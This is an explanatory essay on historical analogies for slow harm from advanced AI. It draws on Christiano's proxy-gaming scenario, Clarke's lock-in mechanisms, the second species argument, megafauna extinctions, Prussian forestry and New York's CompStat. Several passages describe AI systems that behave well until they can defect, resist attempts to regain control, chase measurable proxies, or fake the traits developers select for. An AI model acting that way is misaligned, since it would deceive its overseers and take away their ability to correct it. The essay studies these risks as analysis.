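# Historical analogies for large, slow harm from highly capable AI

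## The claim about AI and the cases set beside it

A historical analogy for AI risk uses a past case, such as the British settlement of New Zealand or the spread of leaded petrol, to argue for a conclusion about highly capable artificial intelligence. Some of these analogies support the claim that a capable AI, or a great many of them, could do severe and lasting damage without any sudden attack. The harm would build up over years or generations without a single defining event, and by the time most people agreed that something had gone wrong, they might be unable to put it right.

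Two recent expert assessments define loss of control without mentioning speed, which leaves room for slow harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses nearly the same definition and adds that loss of control could involve one system or many, by accident or by intent.

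### Christiano's slow scenario

The slow picture in its present form comes from Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) wrote that failure would probably look different from the stereotyped AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. He told a two-part story of the failure he considered more likely.

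The first part rests on the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but someone who wants to help Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice has no quick score to learn from. Similarly, reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than real control over resources. The reported crime figure is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Institutions already tend to pursue proxies. Christiano argued that machine learning, the technique behind current AI, will widen the gap between proxies and what people want, because it searches through enormous numbers of strategies for those that score well.

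In the rest of the story, companies, police forces and legislatures hand over more of their work to systems that pursue proxies for their goals. At first this goes well, but later pursuing the proxies no longer serves the goals. Companies increasingly profit by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators, and the police create a false sense of security by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. People notice, and for a while they cope by improving the measures and banning the worst abuses. But the repairs grow too complex for human reasoning, so people automate those too, and the systems making the repairs pursue some easily measured objective of their own. Eventually millions of systems with simple goals work against any large attempt to fix things. A state that slows its automation falls behind economically and militarily.

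There may be no point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people do get richer for a while. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". Humans still exist at the end, but their values have become one fairly weak influence among many on the future.

The second part ends in sudden catastrophe. Training might accidentally produce systems that seek influence, behave well for as long as that serves them, and stop once society could no longer recover from many of them failing together. Even this differs from the stereotype, because by then the systems have made themselves useful across the economy and people have willingly given them their positions.

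The contrast with sudden takeover is only partial. In the discussion under the post, Carl Shulman, another researcher, complained that readers were concluding that no robot army ever seizes anything in these scenarios. Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow the slow part, perhaps after something like a year. The slow part matters because it contains the last moments when people could have acted, but it could seem brief to an onlooker. Christiano wrote that if there is a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's whole energy output) in 2050, it is not clear that anyone cares what happened in 2048 and 2049. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, likewise notes that "gradual" may mean a handful of years when describing gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over economy, culture and state as AI replaces people in them.

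Shulman also doubted that the in-between state would last. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the earlier damage, while people who had lost the power to undo it would go on to lose nearly everything. Tobias Baumann asked why powerful AI should worsen the tendency to chase what is easy to measure, since organisations have always done this. Christiano answered that machine learning mostly consists of trying things and doing more of what works, and that he was making a forecast about a particular technology, not claiming that all possible AI must share the weakness. He thereby conceded that the slow scenario depends on how people build AI, and his own median expectation was that they would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

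*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) makes a similar distinction in more general terms. On the *decisive* hypothesis, an AI catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic upheaval, weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The accumulative hypothesis still ends in a sudden collapse, which Christiano's "whimper" scenario does not require.

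### Clarke's five mechanisms of lock-in

Slow harm leaves time to respond. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of notes from August 2025, argues that people will understand a gradual problem much better once it starts to unfold, and that they could use powerful AI to help them deal with it. Anyone who fears slow harm therefore has to explain why this response would fail.

Sam Clarke had tried to do so five years earlier, in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020). Clarke pointed out that AI does not directly cause human extinction in the first part of Christiano's account, so that part must involve lock-in to count as an existential catastrophe in its own right. Lock-in is a state of affairs that those affected can no longer reverse, even if they want to. Clarke described five mechanisms that could produce lock-in.

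1. Short-term incentives and collective action. Companies want profit and politicians want re-election, and whoever declines to use AI for these ends loses ground to those who use it. This is a collective action problem, a situation in which each party gains by doing what leaves all of them worse off. A police chief may know that a cheap crime-prediction program is biased and still keep it, because dropping it would probably raise the reported crime rate and hurt the chief's career.

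2. Regulatory capture. Those who profit from the systems will try to gain control of the regulators who are supposed to restrain them. Facebook, for instance, spent $17 million on lobbying the US government in 2019, when regulators were trying to bring in new rules after the trouble over user data and misinformation in the 2016 election.

3. Genuine ambiguity. Defenders of the new arrangements can point to rising figures, while critics may have only a vague sense that the world is not as good as it could be. People still disagree in the same way about whether capitalism is good or bad in the long run.

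4. Dependency and deskilling. Dependency is reliance on a system so deep that giving it up would itself be a disaster, and deskilling makes it worse, since a society whose doctors and lawyers are mostly AI systems would probably close most of its medical and law schools. If research suggested that electricity would eventually make the future worse, people would modify the grid and try to refute the research, but they would hardly switch the power off.

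5. Opposition to taking back influence. Attempts to regain control would lower the scores that the AI systems pursue, which gives the systems a reason to resist. The computer scientist Stuart Russell claims that recommendation algorithms already make their users' views more extreme, because people with extreme views click more predictably.

The first three mechanisms explain delay, and Clarke argues that the last two are needed to make it permanent. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who commented on the post, likewise put most weight on dependency and opposition. Shah was less sure of the policing example, because people might on reflection prefer lower crime with a biased algorithm to higher crime with biased humans. Clarke granted this but added that early uses of this kind could set a precedent for later, more harmful ones.

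How much opposition to expect depends on what kind of AI people build. Clarke imagines an automated police service whose only task is to minimise complaints by the end of each day. It would have no reason to run a long campaign to convince the public that complaining is pointless, though it might offer better protection to people who do not complain. A more general system with longer time horizons could divide its opponents or cut funding for research into AI that pursues harder-to-measure goals.

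Clarke leaves open how bad a locked-in world would be. The possibilities range from humans slowly dying out, much as insects are now, to humans living fairly good lives among AI systems whose proxies, after many corrections, have captured much of what people value. So even a convincing case for lock-in would not establish that the damage would be severe, which is part of the original claim.

### The parts of an analogy

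Clarke supported the five mechanisms with three historical precedents, and called them "far from decisive evidence". To see what such precedents can contribute it helps to take an analogy apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the basic form in three steps:

- Two things, a source S and a target T, are known to be alike in some ways.
- The source also has a property Q.
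- So the target plausibly has Q as well, or a close counterpart of it.

In the historical analogies, the target is advanced AI, and the source case is the past case from which the analogy draws its conclusion. An analogy does not guarantee its conclusion. The entry gives the example of Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century philosopher, who observed that other planets, like the earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that some have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think them inhabited.

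The facts on Reid's list were true, but the argument is weak because they were far from sufficient to produce inhabitants. A stronger analogy needs a shared mechanism, one that brought about the outcome in the source case and is also at work in the target. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines analogy along these lines, as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) uses the standard example of a plumbing system and an electric circuit, which look nothing alike, though people can reason from one to the other.

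A disanalogy that matters is a difference between the past case and AI that weakens or blocks the conclusion. Surface differences therefore do little to weaken an analogy. Settlers had ships and AI systems have none, but this matters only if ships were essential to how the settlers gained control. Whether a difference matters also depends on which conclusion is being drawn. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between AI and nuclear technology, lists differences including that AI is intangible software and that private industry dominates it, whereas states controlled the early nuclear programmes. The first difference is a serious obstacle to using weapons counts and inspections as a model for AI, but it matters much less when the comparison is about how rivals behave in an arms race.

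Clarke's remark about electricity is a short example with all the parts of an analogy. The source case is a society that runs on electric power, the mechanism is dependency, and the conclusion is that a society that ran on AI would keep using it even after learning that it did harm. One difference strengthens the conclusion, because an electrified economy still needs human workers at most stages, while in the slow scenario AI does most of the work and people may forget how to do it. Another difference limits the comparison, because AI might resist being shut down, which a power station cannot do.

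### Agents and technologies

That last difference divides the historical cases into two kinds. In some, the harm came from a capable agent, meaning a person, group, organisation, species or machine that pursues goals effectively across many situations. Settlers wanted land and a trading company wanted revenue, and both could change their methods when someone got in their way. In others, the harm came from the spread of a technology that had no goals. People adopted it for their own reasons, and competition kept them using it.

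A historical case can show less about AI if the harmful thing in it could not act. Incentives, capture, ambiguity and dependency can all operate when the harmful thing is inert. Opposition, at least in its stronger form, requires something that notices the attempt to remove it and acts. Of Clarke's three precedents, only the colonisation of New Zealand includes this kind of opposition. Farming persisted through competition and dependency, and the physics of the climate system makes the damage from climate change irreversible. A technology case can therefore support the claim that people would keep using a harmful AI for a long time, but it is poor evidence that the AI would resist removal.

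The division is rougher than it sounds, because no technology spreads by itself. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland: technology opens a door, and people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička uses it to criticise gradual scenarios, including Kasirzadeh's, for depicting a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The criticism is fair, though limited, and it also applies to careless use of the technology cases. Companies with definite goals sold leaded petrol and defended it, and it counts as a technology case only because the lead itself had no goals.

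AI could fall on either side. A program that ranks neighbourhoods by predicted crime is a technology in this sense, and a system that plans for months towards some end is closer to an agent. Christiano's slow scenario starts near the first and drifts towards the second. The main historical cases sort like this, with approximate dates:

| Source case | Kind | Time span |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and other large animals | Agent | From about 50,000 years ago |
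| Forests managed for timber yield | Agent (state forestry offices) | From the late 18th century |
| Police statistics in New York | Agent (a police department) | From 1994 |
| The Māori and the British | Agent | 1769–1872 |
| The East India Company | Agent | 1600–1874 |
| Leaded petrol | Technology | 1920s–2021 |
| Fossil fuels | Technology | 18th century to the present |
| Chemicals that deplete the ozone layer | Technology | About 1930 to the present |
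| Farming | Technology | From about 12,000 years ago |
| The factory | Technology | From about 1760 |
| Oil states | Technology, loosely: oil income has no goals | Mid-20th century to the present |
| Working horses | Technology (the engine) | About 1910–1960 |

Most of these cases took at least decades, and several took centuries, while Christiano's slow period might last only a few years. Clarke thought that greater speed could help or hurt. If the effects of climate change had appeared sooner, they might have served as a warning shot (an early, limited harm that alerts people to a larger one), and governments might have acted together. But institutions move slowly even when they are alarmed, and if the change is fast enough, the catastrophe itself may be the first warning. Clarke was very uncertain where AI would fall between these two possibilities, but leaned towards thinking that faster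 is worse.

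## Harm as a side effect: humans and other large animals

As humans spread across the world, most large land animals died out. This history is the basis for one of the best-known arguments for worrying about AI, that a more capable species decides what happens to less capable ones and can ruin them without hating them.

### The gorilla problem and the second species argument

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell defined the gorilla problem as the question of whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world that also contains much more intelligent machines. Gorillas are stronger than people, but people decide what happens to the forests where gorillas live. "Their species has essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow," Russell said in an NZ Herald interview.

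Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that intelligence gives humans power over the world and other species, and that because humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence, they will have to find a way to keep power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves. Power here means the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. Humans could lose this power to a highly competent machine, even one without consciousness or purposes of its own, if the people who gave it its objective could not say completely and correctly what they wanted.

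Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, called this the "second species" argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful species on earth. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do well at a very wide range of tasks.) Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, broke the argument into four premises:

1. People will build AIs that are much better than humans at using general cognitive skills to understand the world.
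2. These AIs will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals, because many training environments reinforce goal-directed behaviour and the goals will sometimes grow in scope.
3. By default those goals will conflict with what people want, because human desires are complex and the existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.
4. Such AIs would gain control of humanity's future through their superior intelligence, technology and coordination. How readily they could do so depends on the speed of AI development, how well people understand and constrain the systems, and how well people cooperate.

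Ngo was most confident that people will build such AIs and least confident that the AIs will have large-scale goals. The history of other species mainly supports the fourth premise, that superior intelligence leads to control. It gives no reason to expect that people will fail to shape an AI's goals. Ngo also worried that the arguments about goals relied too much on the human example, since humans owe their success to a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as to intelligence, and an AI might lack that drive.

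Even the claim that intelligence brings control is open to dispute. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* lists the objection that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not obviously dominated them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, similarly notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them. Perhaps intelligence brings control only when combined with something else, most obviously culture. A single human with no tools or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so human dominance may rest on the ability to store knowledge and pass it on. This is a good objection to treating individual intelligence as the whole explanation, but it offers limited reassurance about AI, because AI systems can also share information, and Carlsmith notes that they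 could form groups and develop their own technology.

The second species argument leaves open how long the loss of control would take. Ngo treated Christiano's slow scenario separately, as an example of harm from structural change, and was inclined to give such arguments little credence until someone had explored them much more thoroughly. The extinction of the large animals is relevant because a more capable species caused it slowly.

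### Fifty thousand years of extinctions

Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, count 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed a tonne or more. By the year 1000, 46 of them (81%) had died out. The 11 survivors were three species of elephant, four of rhinoceros, the common hippopotamus, the giraffe and two wild relatives of cattle. Among all land mammals of at least 100 kg, 134 species died out, including 14 that had lived only on islands.

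Most smaller species survived. Comparatively few mainland mammals weighing 10 to 49 kg went extinct, and very few weighing 1 to 9 kg did. No other extinction in the last 66 million years was so strongly biased towards large animals.

The losses were lightest in sub-Saharan Africa and southern Asia and heaviest in Australia:

| Region | Approximate dates | What disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Various | Moderate losses, including an elephant, a giant buffalo and a giant warthog |
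| Southern Asia | Various | Moderate losses, including an elephant, a hippopotamus and a giant tapir |
| Northern Eurasia | 60,000–5,000 years ago, varying by region | Heavier losses, including the woolly mammoth, several rhinoceroses and giant deer |
| North and South America | From 20,000–15,000 to as late as 7,000–5,000 years ago | Very heavy losses, including all elephant relatives, ground sloths and native horses |
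| Australia | Mainly 60,000–40,000 years ago | Every land species of 50 kg or more |
| Madagascar | About 1,000 years ago | Elephant birds and other large animals |
| New Zealand | About 600 years ago | The moa, a group of giant flightless birds |

The surviving species also became rarer. Genetic data from 139 living species of large mammals show strong prehistoric declines in more than 90% of them, with greater declines in heavier species.

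### People or climate

Naturalists have argued about the cause for more than 200 years. In the 1960s the American scientist Paul Martin, drawing on radiocarbon dates, proposed that humans spreading around the globe with specialised hunting weapons had quickly killed off the large animals. This hypothesis became known as overkill. The main rival explanation is that the abrupt warmings and coolings of the last ice age destroyed the animals' habitats by turning grassland into forest in some places and bringing long droughts to others.

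Svenning and colleagues find little support for climate as a major cause. The earth went through many earlier ice ages, several of them colder, without disproportionately losing its large animals. Elephants and their relatives lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, through intense climate changes, and have been absent only for about the last 10,000 years. The timing also varies too much between continents for any single climatic event to explain it.

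A further test uses the spores of certain fungi that grow on dung. A drop in these spores in sediment indicates a drop in the number of large plant-eaters. In parts of North America the spores declined about 14,000 to 13,000 years ago, before the Younger Dryas cold spell. In Australia they declined about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was not changing much.

*Megafauna extinctions in the late-Quaternary are linked to human range expansion* (2023) also concludes that humans had the overriding effect. But researchers are divided. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025), a systematic review of 360 papers, found 82 that gave humans as the main cause, 82 that gave climate and 71 that gave a mixture. About a third gave no main cause. Opinion varies by discipline. Papers in ecology journals favoured humans over climate by 36% to 17%, while papers in Quaternary science,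 the study of the last 2.6 million years, favoured climate by 31% to 15%. Most archaeology papers (58%) gave no main cause.

Counting papers is a poor way to weigh the evidence, because many cover only one region or species. Climate explanations dominate in studies of Eurasia and the Arctic, whereas global studies overwhelmingly favour humans as the cause. The case for humans still has gaps. Some Australian species have no direct dates, others seem to have vanished well before people arrived, and some survived for tens of thousands of years after people arrived. Martin argued that overkill would leave little direct evidence, and critics replied that treating missing evidence as support makes the hypothesis a matter of faith.

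A mixed explanation would support the AI argument nearly as well as a purely human one. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions*, a review of past episodes of climate change, allows that environmental change made species more vulnerable, and people could then have wiped out animals that had survived earlier upheavals. If climate alone had caused the continental extinctions, the argument would lose most but not all of its evidence, because nearly every study of island extinctions attributes them to humans, and the moa died out long after the ice age ended.

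### A loss too slow to notice

In 2001, the palaeontologist John Alroy used a computer simulation of North America at the end of the last ice age to test whether hunters could have driven large animals extinct without realising it. The simulation tracked human population growth, hunting, and the numbers of 41 species of large plant-eaters. Alroy assumed that the human population grew slowly and put only limited effort into hunting. Even so, the largest animals were hunted to extinction in the simulation, which correctly predicted the fate of 32 of the 41 species, as Scientific American's *Humans Drove Mammoths and Other Megafauna to Extinction* reported.

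Getting 32 of the 41 species right is weak evidence by itself, because 30 of them are extinct and guessing "extinct" every time would have got 30 right. The more useful result is that modest hunting was enough to cause the extinctions. This answers the objection that small bands of people could never have killed so many animals, though it does not establish that hunting killed them.

In *Humans Hunted Mammals to Extinction in North America* (Gallessich, 2001), his university's announcement of the work, Alroy estimated that the extinction took about 1,000 years. He said of the hunters, "It took so long that they didn't realize it until it was too late."

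Some simple arithmetic shows how this is possible. Suppose that a population of large animals can grow by 2% a year, and that hunters take 2.5% of it every year. The population then shrinks by 0.5% a year, and after *t* years the share that remains is 0.995 to the power *t*. For a herd of 10,000 the figures are:

| Years of hunting | Animals left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 30 | 8,604 |
| 100 | 6,058 |
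| 500 | 816 |
| 920 | 99 |

Over the 30 years that one person hunts, the herd shrinks by about 14%, which would be easy to miss among good and bad years. Each generation takes the herd it grew up with as normal. After about 920 years, 99% of the animals are gone. If the hunters had taken only slightly less, 1.5% a year, the herd would have grown. Large animals are especially vulnerable because they breed slowly. The same hunting would barely affect a species that could grow by 30% a year.

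The calculation depends on hunters taking a constant share of the herd each year. If they took a constant number instead, 250 animals every year, the herd would be gone in about 81 years, and old people would remember when it was large. If they stopped hunting the animals once the herd became hard to find, it might survive. The decline in Alroy's simulation was also somewhat uneven. As the human population grew, animal numbers stayed roughly constant for about 500 years and then dropped. People who lived through the drop may well have noticed it, though its cause had begun centuries earlier.

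Noticing the decline might not have helped much. A band that spared a mammoth could not stop the next band from killing it, so it would have given up food with no assurance that the animal would survive. This is the kind of collective action problem Clarke described, and extinction is about as complete as lock-in can be.

### Apes did not design humans

The extinctions show that indifference to a species' survival can be enough to destroy it. The hunters meant to kill individual animals, but nobody had to want the species gone. The hunters may even have revered these animals, since prehistoric art around the world often depicts the largest animals more than any others. The extinctions cannot show that AI will be indifferent to people, and the two cases differ a good deal on this question.

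Carlsmith thinks the most important difference is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI. Developers choose what a system learns from, reward some kinds of behaviour and discard versions they dislike. Carlsmith treats whether this control will be good enough as a separate question, so the difference weakens the analogy but doesn't rule out similar harm from AI.

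Training AI on human writing may not make it less indifferent to the harm it causes. In a 2023 interview with CNN, Russell said that the people who wrote the text had purposes, and that a system trained to imitate them may end up with similar kinds of goals. He stressed that nobody knows whether current systems have goals of their own. If they do acquire human goals, they could still cause harm as a side effect, as the hunters did when they wiped out the mammoth while trying to feed their families.

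In Alroy's account, the hunters did not see what they were doing, and the animals could not have organised a defence even if they had understood it. The AI case is also different in that the victims would be people, who keep records. A hunter would not notice a decline of 0.5% a year, but it would be clear in a century of statistics if someone were measuring the right thing. The arithmetic therefore explains how a capable agent could do slow harm without noticing, but it is a much less persuasive explanation of why the victims would fail to respond.

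Indifference is not permanent either. Europe's grey wolf population has grown by more than 1,800% since the 1960s, and its bison population by more than 16,000%, largely because people became more willing to live with them. These recoveries also illustrate Russell's point about gorillas, because the animals' fate depended largely on human attitudes.

### A chimpanzee or a dog

People also disagree about which animal an AI resembles, and so about how far training can make it safe. On a podcast with Rob Wiblin, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra compared developing AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. In her comparison, the animal may be charming when young, but it is fundamentally alien to its keepers and could tear someone's face off as an adult, however well they raise it. Matthew Barnett, who thinks arguments about AI risk rely too much on analogies of any kind, asked why Cotra had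 picked a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever, which he considered equally valid.

Barnett granted that the chimpanzee analogy shows that a well-raised AI could turn out dangerous. But he argued that it gives no evidence that this is likely, and that people chose it for the unpleasant image it evokes. He instead expected AIs that people deliberately shape to fill human roles, that share many human concepts because they learned from human data, and that customers buy because they can trust them.

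One reader replied that the chimpanzee comparison is useful because many people liken AI to a child and assume that kind treatment will make it good, while a hand-reared chimpanzee shows that upbringing has limits. The same reader pointed out that Cotra and Wiblin had also discussed a more comforting comparison, with a tool such as Google Maps. Barnett answered that few well-informed optimists think of AI that way, so the comparison did not fairly represent their side. He agreed that appearances can deceive, but asked for evidence that they do in this case. He thought it was uncertain whether AI would be safe by default, and that the chimpanzee comparison did not help to answer the question.

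Barnett is right that the choice of animal is no substitute for evidence. Still, the difference between the two animals is instructive. Dogs descend from wolves, and people bred them over thousands of years for traits that included getting on with humans. A hand-reared chimpanzee has had a human upbringing but no such breeding. Training an AI is arguably closer to breeding than to upbringing, because it changes the system itself and developers keep the versions that behave well. To that extent, the dog is the better comparison.

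But dog breeders were always more capable than their dogs. If AI becomes more capable than people, people may end up like dogs, dependent on the goodwill of others, or like working horses, which people kept in large numbers only until engines could replace them. A very capable AI might also work out which traits its developers are looking for and fake them, which a dog cannot do. Breeders and AI developers can select only for what they observe, so a developer who keeps the systems that give friendly answers will get friendly answers, whether or not those systems have friendly aims.

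## Harm behind good figures: forests, police statistics and other measured targets

Like a breeder who selects for looks, an organisation that manages by numbers gets more of what it can observe. A capable organisation can raise a proxy such as timber yield for years while the forest gets worse. Unlike the mammoth hunters, who had no figures, the foresters and police chiefs in these cases had plenty, and the figures mostly looked good.

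### Ten units of effort

Suppose that an organisation divides ten units of effort between a good that it measures, *m*, and a good that it does not measure, *u*. A forestry office might divide its work between growing timber and looking after the soil. Both goods have diminishing returns, so the first unit of effort achieves more than the tenth, and the true value of the result is √*m* + √*u*. The best split is then five and five. But if the office's superiors see only the measured part, √*m*, they will welcome every move away from that split:

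| Effort on *m* / *u* | Change in measured part | Change in true value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 / 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 / 4 | +9.5% | −0.5% |
| 7 / 3 | +18% | −2% |
| 8 / 2 | +26% | −5% |
| 9 / 1 | +34% | −11% |
| 10 / 0 | +41% | −29% |

The measured part improves at every step, but true value hardly changes at first, because near an even split the gain in one good almost makes up for the loss in the other. Taking the last unit of effort from *u* reduces true value about 37 times as much as taking the first. An agent therefore does a lot of harm only when it pursues the proxy skilfully and thoroughly, which is a reason to worry more about proxies as agents become more capable.

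Pressure to improve the figures can help at first. If an organisation neglects the measured good, with a split of 2/8, moving to 5/5 raises true value by about 5%, and observers would reasonably conclude that the target works.

How much is lost depends on how far one good can replace the other. If value were *m* + *u*, shifting effort from one to the other would lose nothing. If people needed both goods, so that value were √*m* × √*u*, the 8/2 split would lose 20% of the value of an even split, and the 10/0 split would lose all of it. The model leaves out time, so the loss comes late only if the organisation shifts its effort gradually. It also assumes that the organisation reports *m* honestly, which the New York police did not always do.

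### Forests grown to fit the tables

Officials in Prussia and Saxony developed scientific forestry between about 1765 and 1800. The political scientist James Scott made it famous outside forestry in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), as a parable about states that see only what they can count. In Scott's account, German rulers saw a forest mainly as a single number, the annual revenue from its timber. Villagers used the forest to graze animals and to gather fruit, firewood, fodder and medicines, but little of this brought the state any money.

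Felling had degraded many of the old oak and beech forests, and wood was running short. Foresters traditionally divided a forest into as many plots as the trees took years to grow and cut one plot a year, assuming that all plots would yield the same. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann tried to measure the trees instead. His assistants walked through a sample plot with boxes of coloured nails, one colour for each of five sizes of tree, and tagged every tree with the nail for its size. They then counted the leftover nails to work out how many trees of each size the plot held. Mathematicians calculated the usable wood in a standard tree, and foresters compiled tables to estimate the yield of an entire forest.

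The foresters then went from measuring forests to growing ones that matched the tables. They cleared the undergrowth, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. Norway spruce, which is hardy and grows fast, became the main species. Foresters had first used it to restore exhausted woodland, but the first crop was so profitable that they made little effort to bring back the mixed forest. The decline in the wood supply reversed, and by the end of the nineteenth century forestry schools in much of Europe and the United States taught the German method.

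Spruce could take eighty years to mature, so few of the people who planted the first crop can have seen how the second turned out. Many of the second crops grew badly. A forester whom Scott quotes put the loss at 20% to 30% of production over two or three generations of pure spruce, and thought it had taken about a century to show clearly. Scott's explanation is that the first crop had lived off soil built up by the old forest. Clearing away dead wood and undergrowth drove out the insects, birds and mammals that help renew the soil, and a forest of identical trees was vulnerable to pests and storms.

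The foresters responded with what they called forest hygiene. They put up nesting boxes to replace the hollow trees, bred ant colonies for schoolchildren to look after, and reintroduced several species of spider, but they kept planting a single species of tree. These repairs resemble those in Christiano's slow scenario, where people keep correcting the results of a bad target without giving up the target.

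### How far the yields really fell

The evidence that second crops generally failed is weak. Evans, who reviewed what foresters know about successive plantation crops, cites reports from 1923 that second- and third-crop spruce was growing poorly over significant areas of Saxony. But according to a review of plantation forestry for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, later investigations did not confirm an extensive problem. Only four major studies anywhere had followed yields from one crop to the next. Evans found few clear cases of widespread decline, apart from damage that researchers blamed on pollution or disease. Scott also links the failures to the word *Waldsterben*, or forest death, but Germans mostly used that word from about 1980, for damage they blamed on air pollution.

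Central European forests have been growing faster. Pretzsch (2018) describes the overall level of growth as "unprecedentedly high" despite droughts. *Tree growth on the fast track*, an article for foresters, reports that trees now reach a given size 20 to 30 years sooner than they once did. Long-running trials found that pure spruce outgrew mixed stands on many sites, so spruce was often the right choice by the foresters' measure.

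Faster growth does not prove that the soil is healthy. Pretzsch attributes the growth to environmental change, and the FAO review raises the question of whether fertiliser, better-bred trees and rising carbon dioxide could be masking real damage to the land. A proxy could hide harm in this way, but that possibility is not evidence that the land has been damaged.

Molder (2017) describes several foresters who thought about more than timber, including Edmund von Berg, who argued in the 1830s and 1840s for keeping broadleaved woodland. There were attempts to protect forest birds and bats as early as the late eighteenth century, though partly because they ate pests. Scott grants that the plan never fully worked in practice, since storms and insects disrupted it and villagers kept grazing their animals and taking firewood.

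The narrower claim that survives is that where spruce replaced mixed forest, villagers lost food, fodder and medicines, and wildlife lost its habitat. These losses began with the first crop, and tables of timber yields would never have recorded them. The villagers knew about their losses but lacked the power to make the state care. The evidence is much weaker for the parable's claim that timber yields themselves eventually collapsed, alerting even the officials. This makes the case more worrying as an analogy for AI, because harm may continue without the measured target ever failing and giving a warning.

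### The New York crime figures

In 1994 the New York police introduced CompStat, a system in which staff mapped reports of seven types of serious crime, such as robbery, burglary and car theft, and senior officers questioned local commanders about the figures at regular meetings. Promotion came to depend on these figures. The psychologist Donald Campbell had warned in 1976 that the more people use a number to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt both the number and the activity it is meant to monitor.

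Clarke uses CompStat as an example of a proxy that may have done more harm than good. Clarke writes that in one year reported crime in New York was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that it was down only about 40%. These figures match a survey of retired officers, but the survey's figures cover about two decades, not one year. Eterno and Silverman (2012), in *Recent editorial Policing by the Numbers in The New York Times*, reported that 60% of the retired officers they surveyed did not trust the official fall of about 80% since 1990. Most of the doubters thought that crime had fallen by less, and their guesses averaged 42%. That average is evidence of what distrustful insiders believed, but it is not a measurement of crime.

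In *The City that Became Safe*, the criminologist Zimring (2011) made better checks by comparing the police figures with records kept by others. Police counts of homicide fell by 82% and matched health department counts almost perfectly from year to year. Police recorded a 94% fall in car theft, and insurance claims implied a fall of just over 90%. Reported robberies fell by 84%, and killings during robberies fell by even more. About half of New York's decline was part of a national one, and Zimring rated CompStat "probably effective" in bringing about the rest. This evidence counts heavily against Clarke's suggestion that CompStat may have left the city less safe than it would otherwise have been.

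Still, these crimes are hard to hide, because a murder leaves a body and the owner of a stolen car usually reports the theft to claim insurance. Police can much more easily record an assault as harassment. Eterno, Verma and Silverman (2014) point out in *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* that visits to the city's emergency rooms for assault rose from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, an increase of 90%, while the police reported a substantial fall. Hospitals may have changed how they recorded such visits, so these figures don't measure the size of the gap either. Most likely, the fall in crime was largely real and the police exaggerated it where they could.

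CompStat did harm beyond the falsified reports. Commanders also had to show activity, and over 35% of retired officers who left from 2002 onwards recalled strong pressure to stop and frisk people, compared with about 9% of those who left before CompStat. By 2009 the police were making more than half a million street stops a year. Zimring found no rigorous evidence that the stops reduced crime. The police mostly stopped young men of colour, who also benefited most from the drop in killings. Fair treatment by the police is a good example of *u*, because nobody at the CompStat meetings was measuring it.

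### How the manipulation came out

Suspicion came early. Two police unions said publicly in 2004 that officers were downgrading crimes. But the department would not let even a city anti-corruption commission see its crime reports, and the chairman resigned over it. For want of the reports, researchers asked the people who had written them. In 2012 Eterno and colleagues emailed 4,069 retired officers, and nearly half replied. They asked whether the officers personally knew of reports changed to make the figures look better, and how much pressure officers had felt, on a scale from 1 to 10:

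| Year of retirement | Knew of altered reports | Pressure to downgrade crimes | Pressure to report accurately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1993 | 30.3% | 3.77 | 5.25 |
| 1994–2001 | 34.5% | 4.16 | 5.75 |
| 2002–2012 | 55.5% | 5.63 | 5.28 |

Manipulation existed before CompStat. It became only slightly more common in the system's first years, when commanders were also pressing harder for accuracy. The big increase came later, when crime had already fallen a long way and further improvement was presumably harder to achieve. Eterno and Silverman, who had criticised CompStat for years, describe it as a good idea that turned into a numbers game. The model would predict roughly this for an organisation that starts at 2/8 and does not stop at 5/5.

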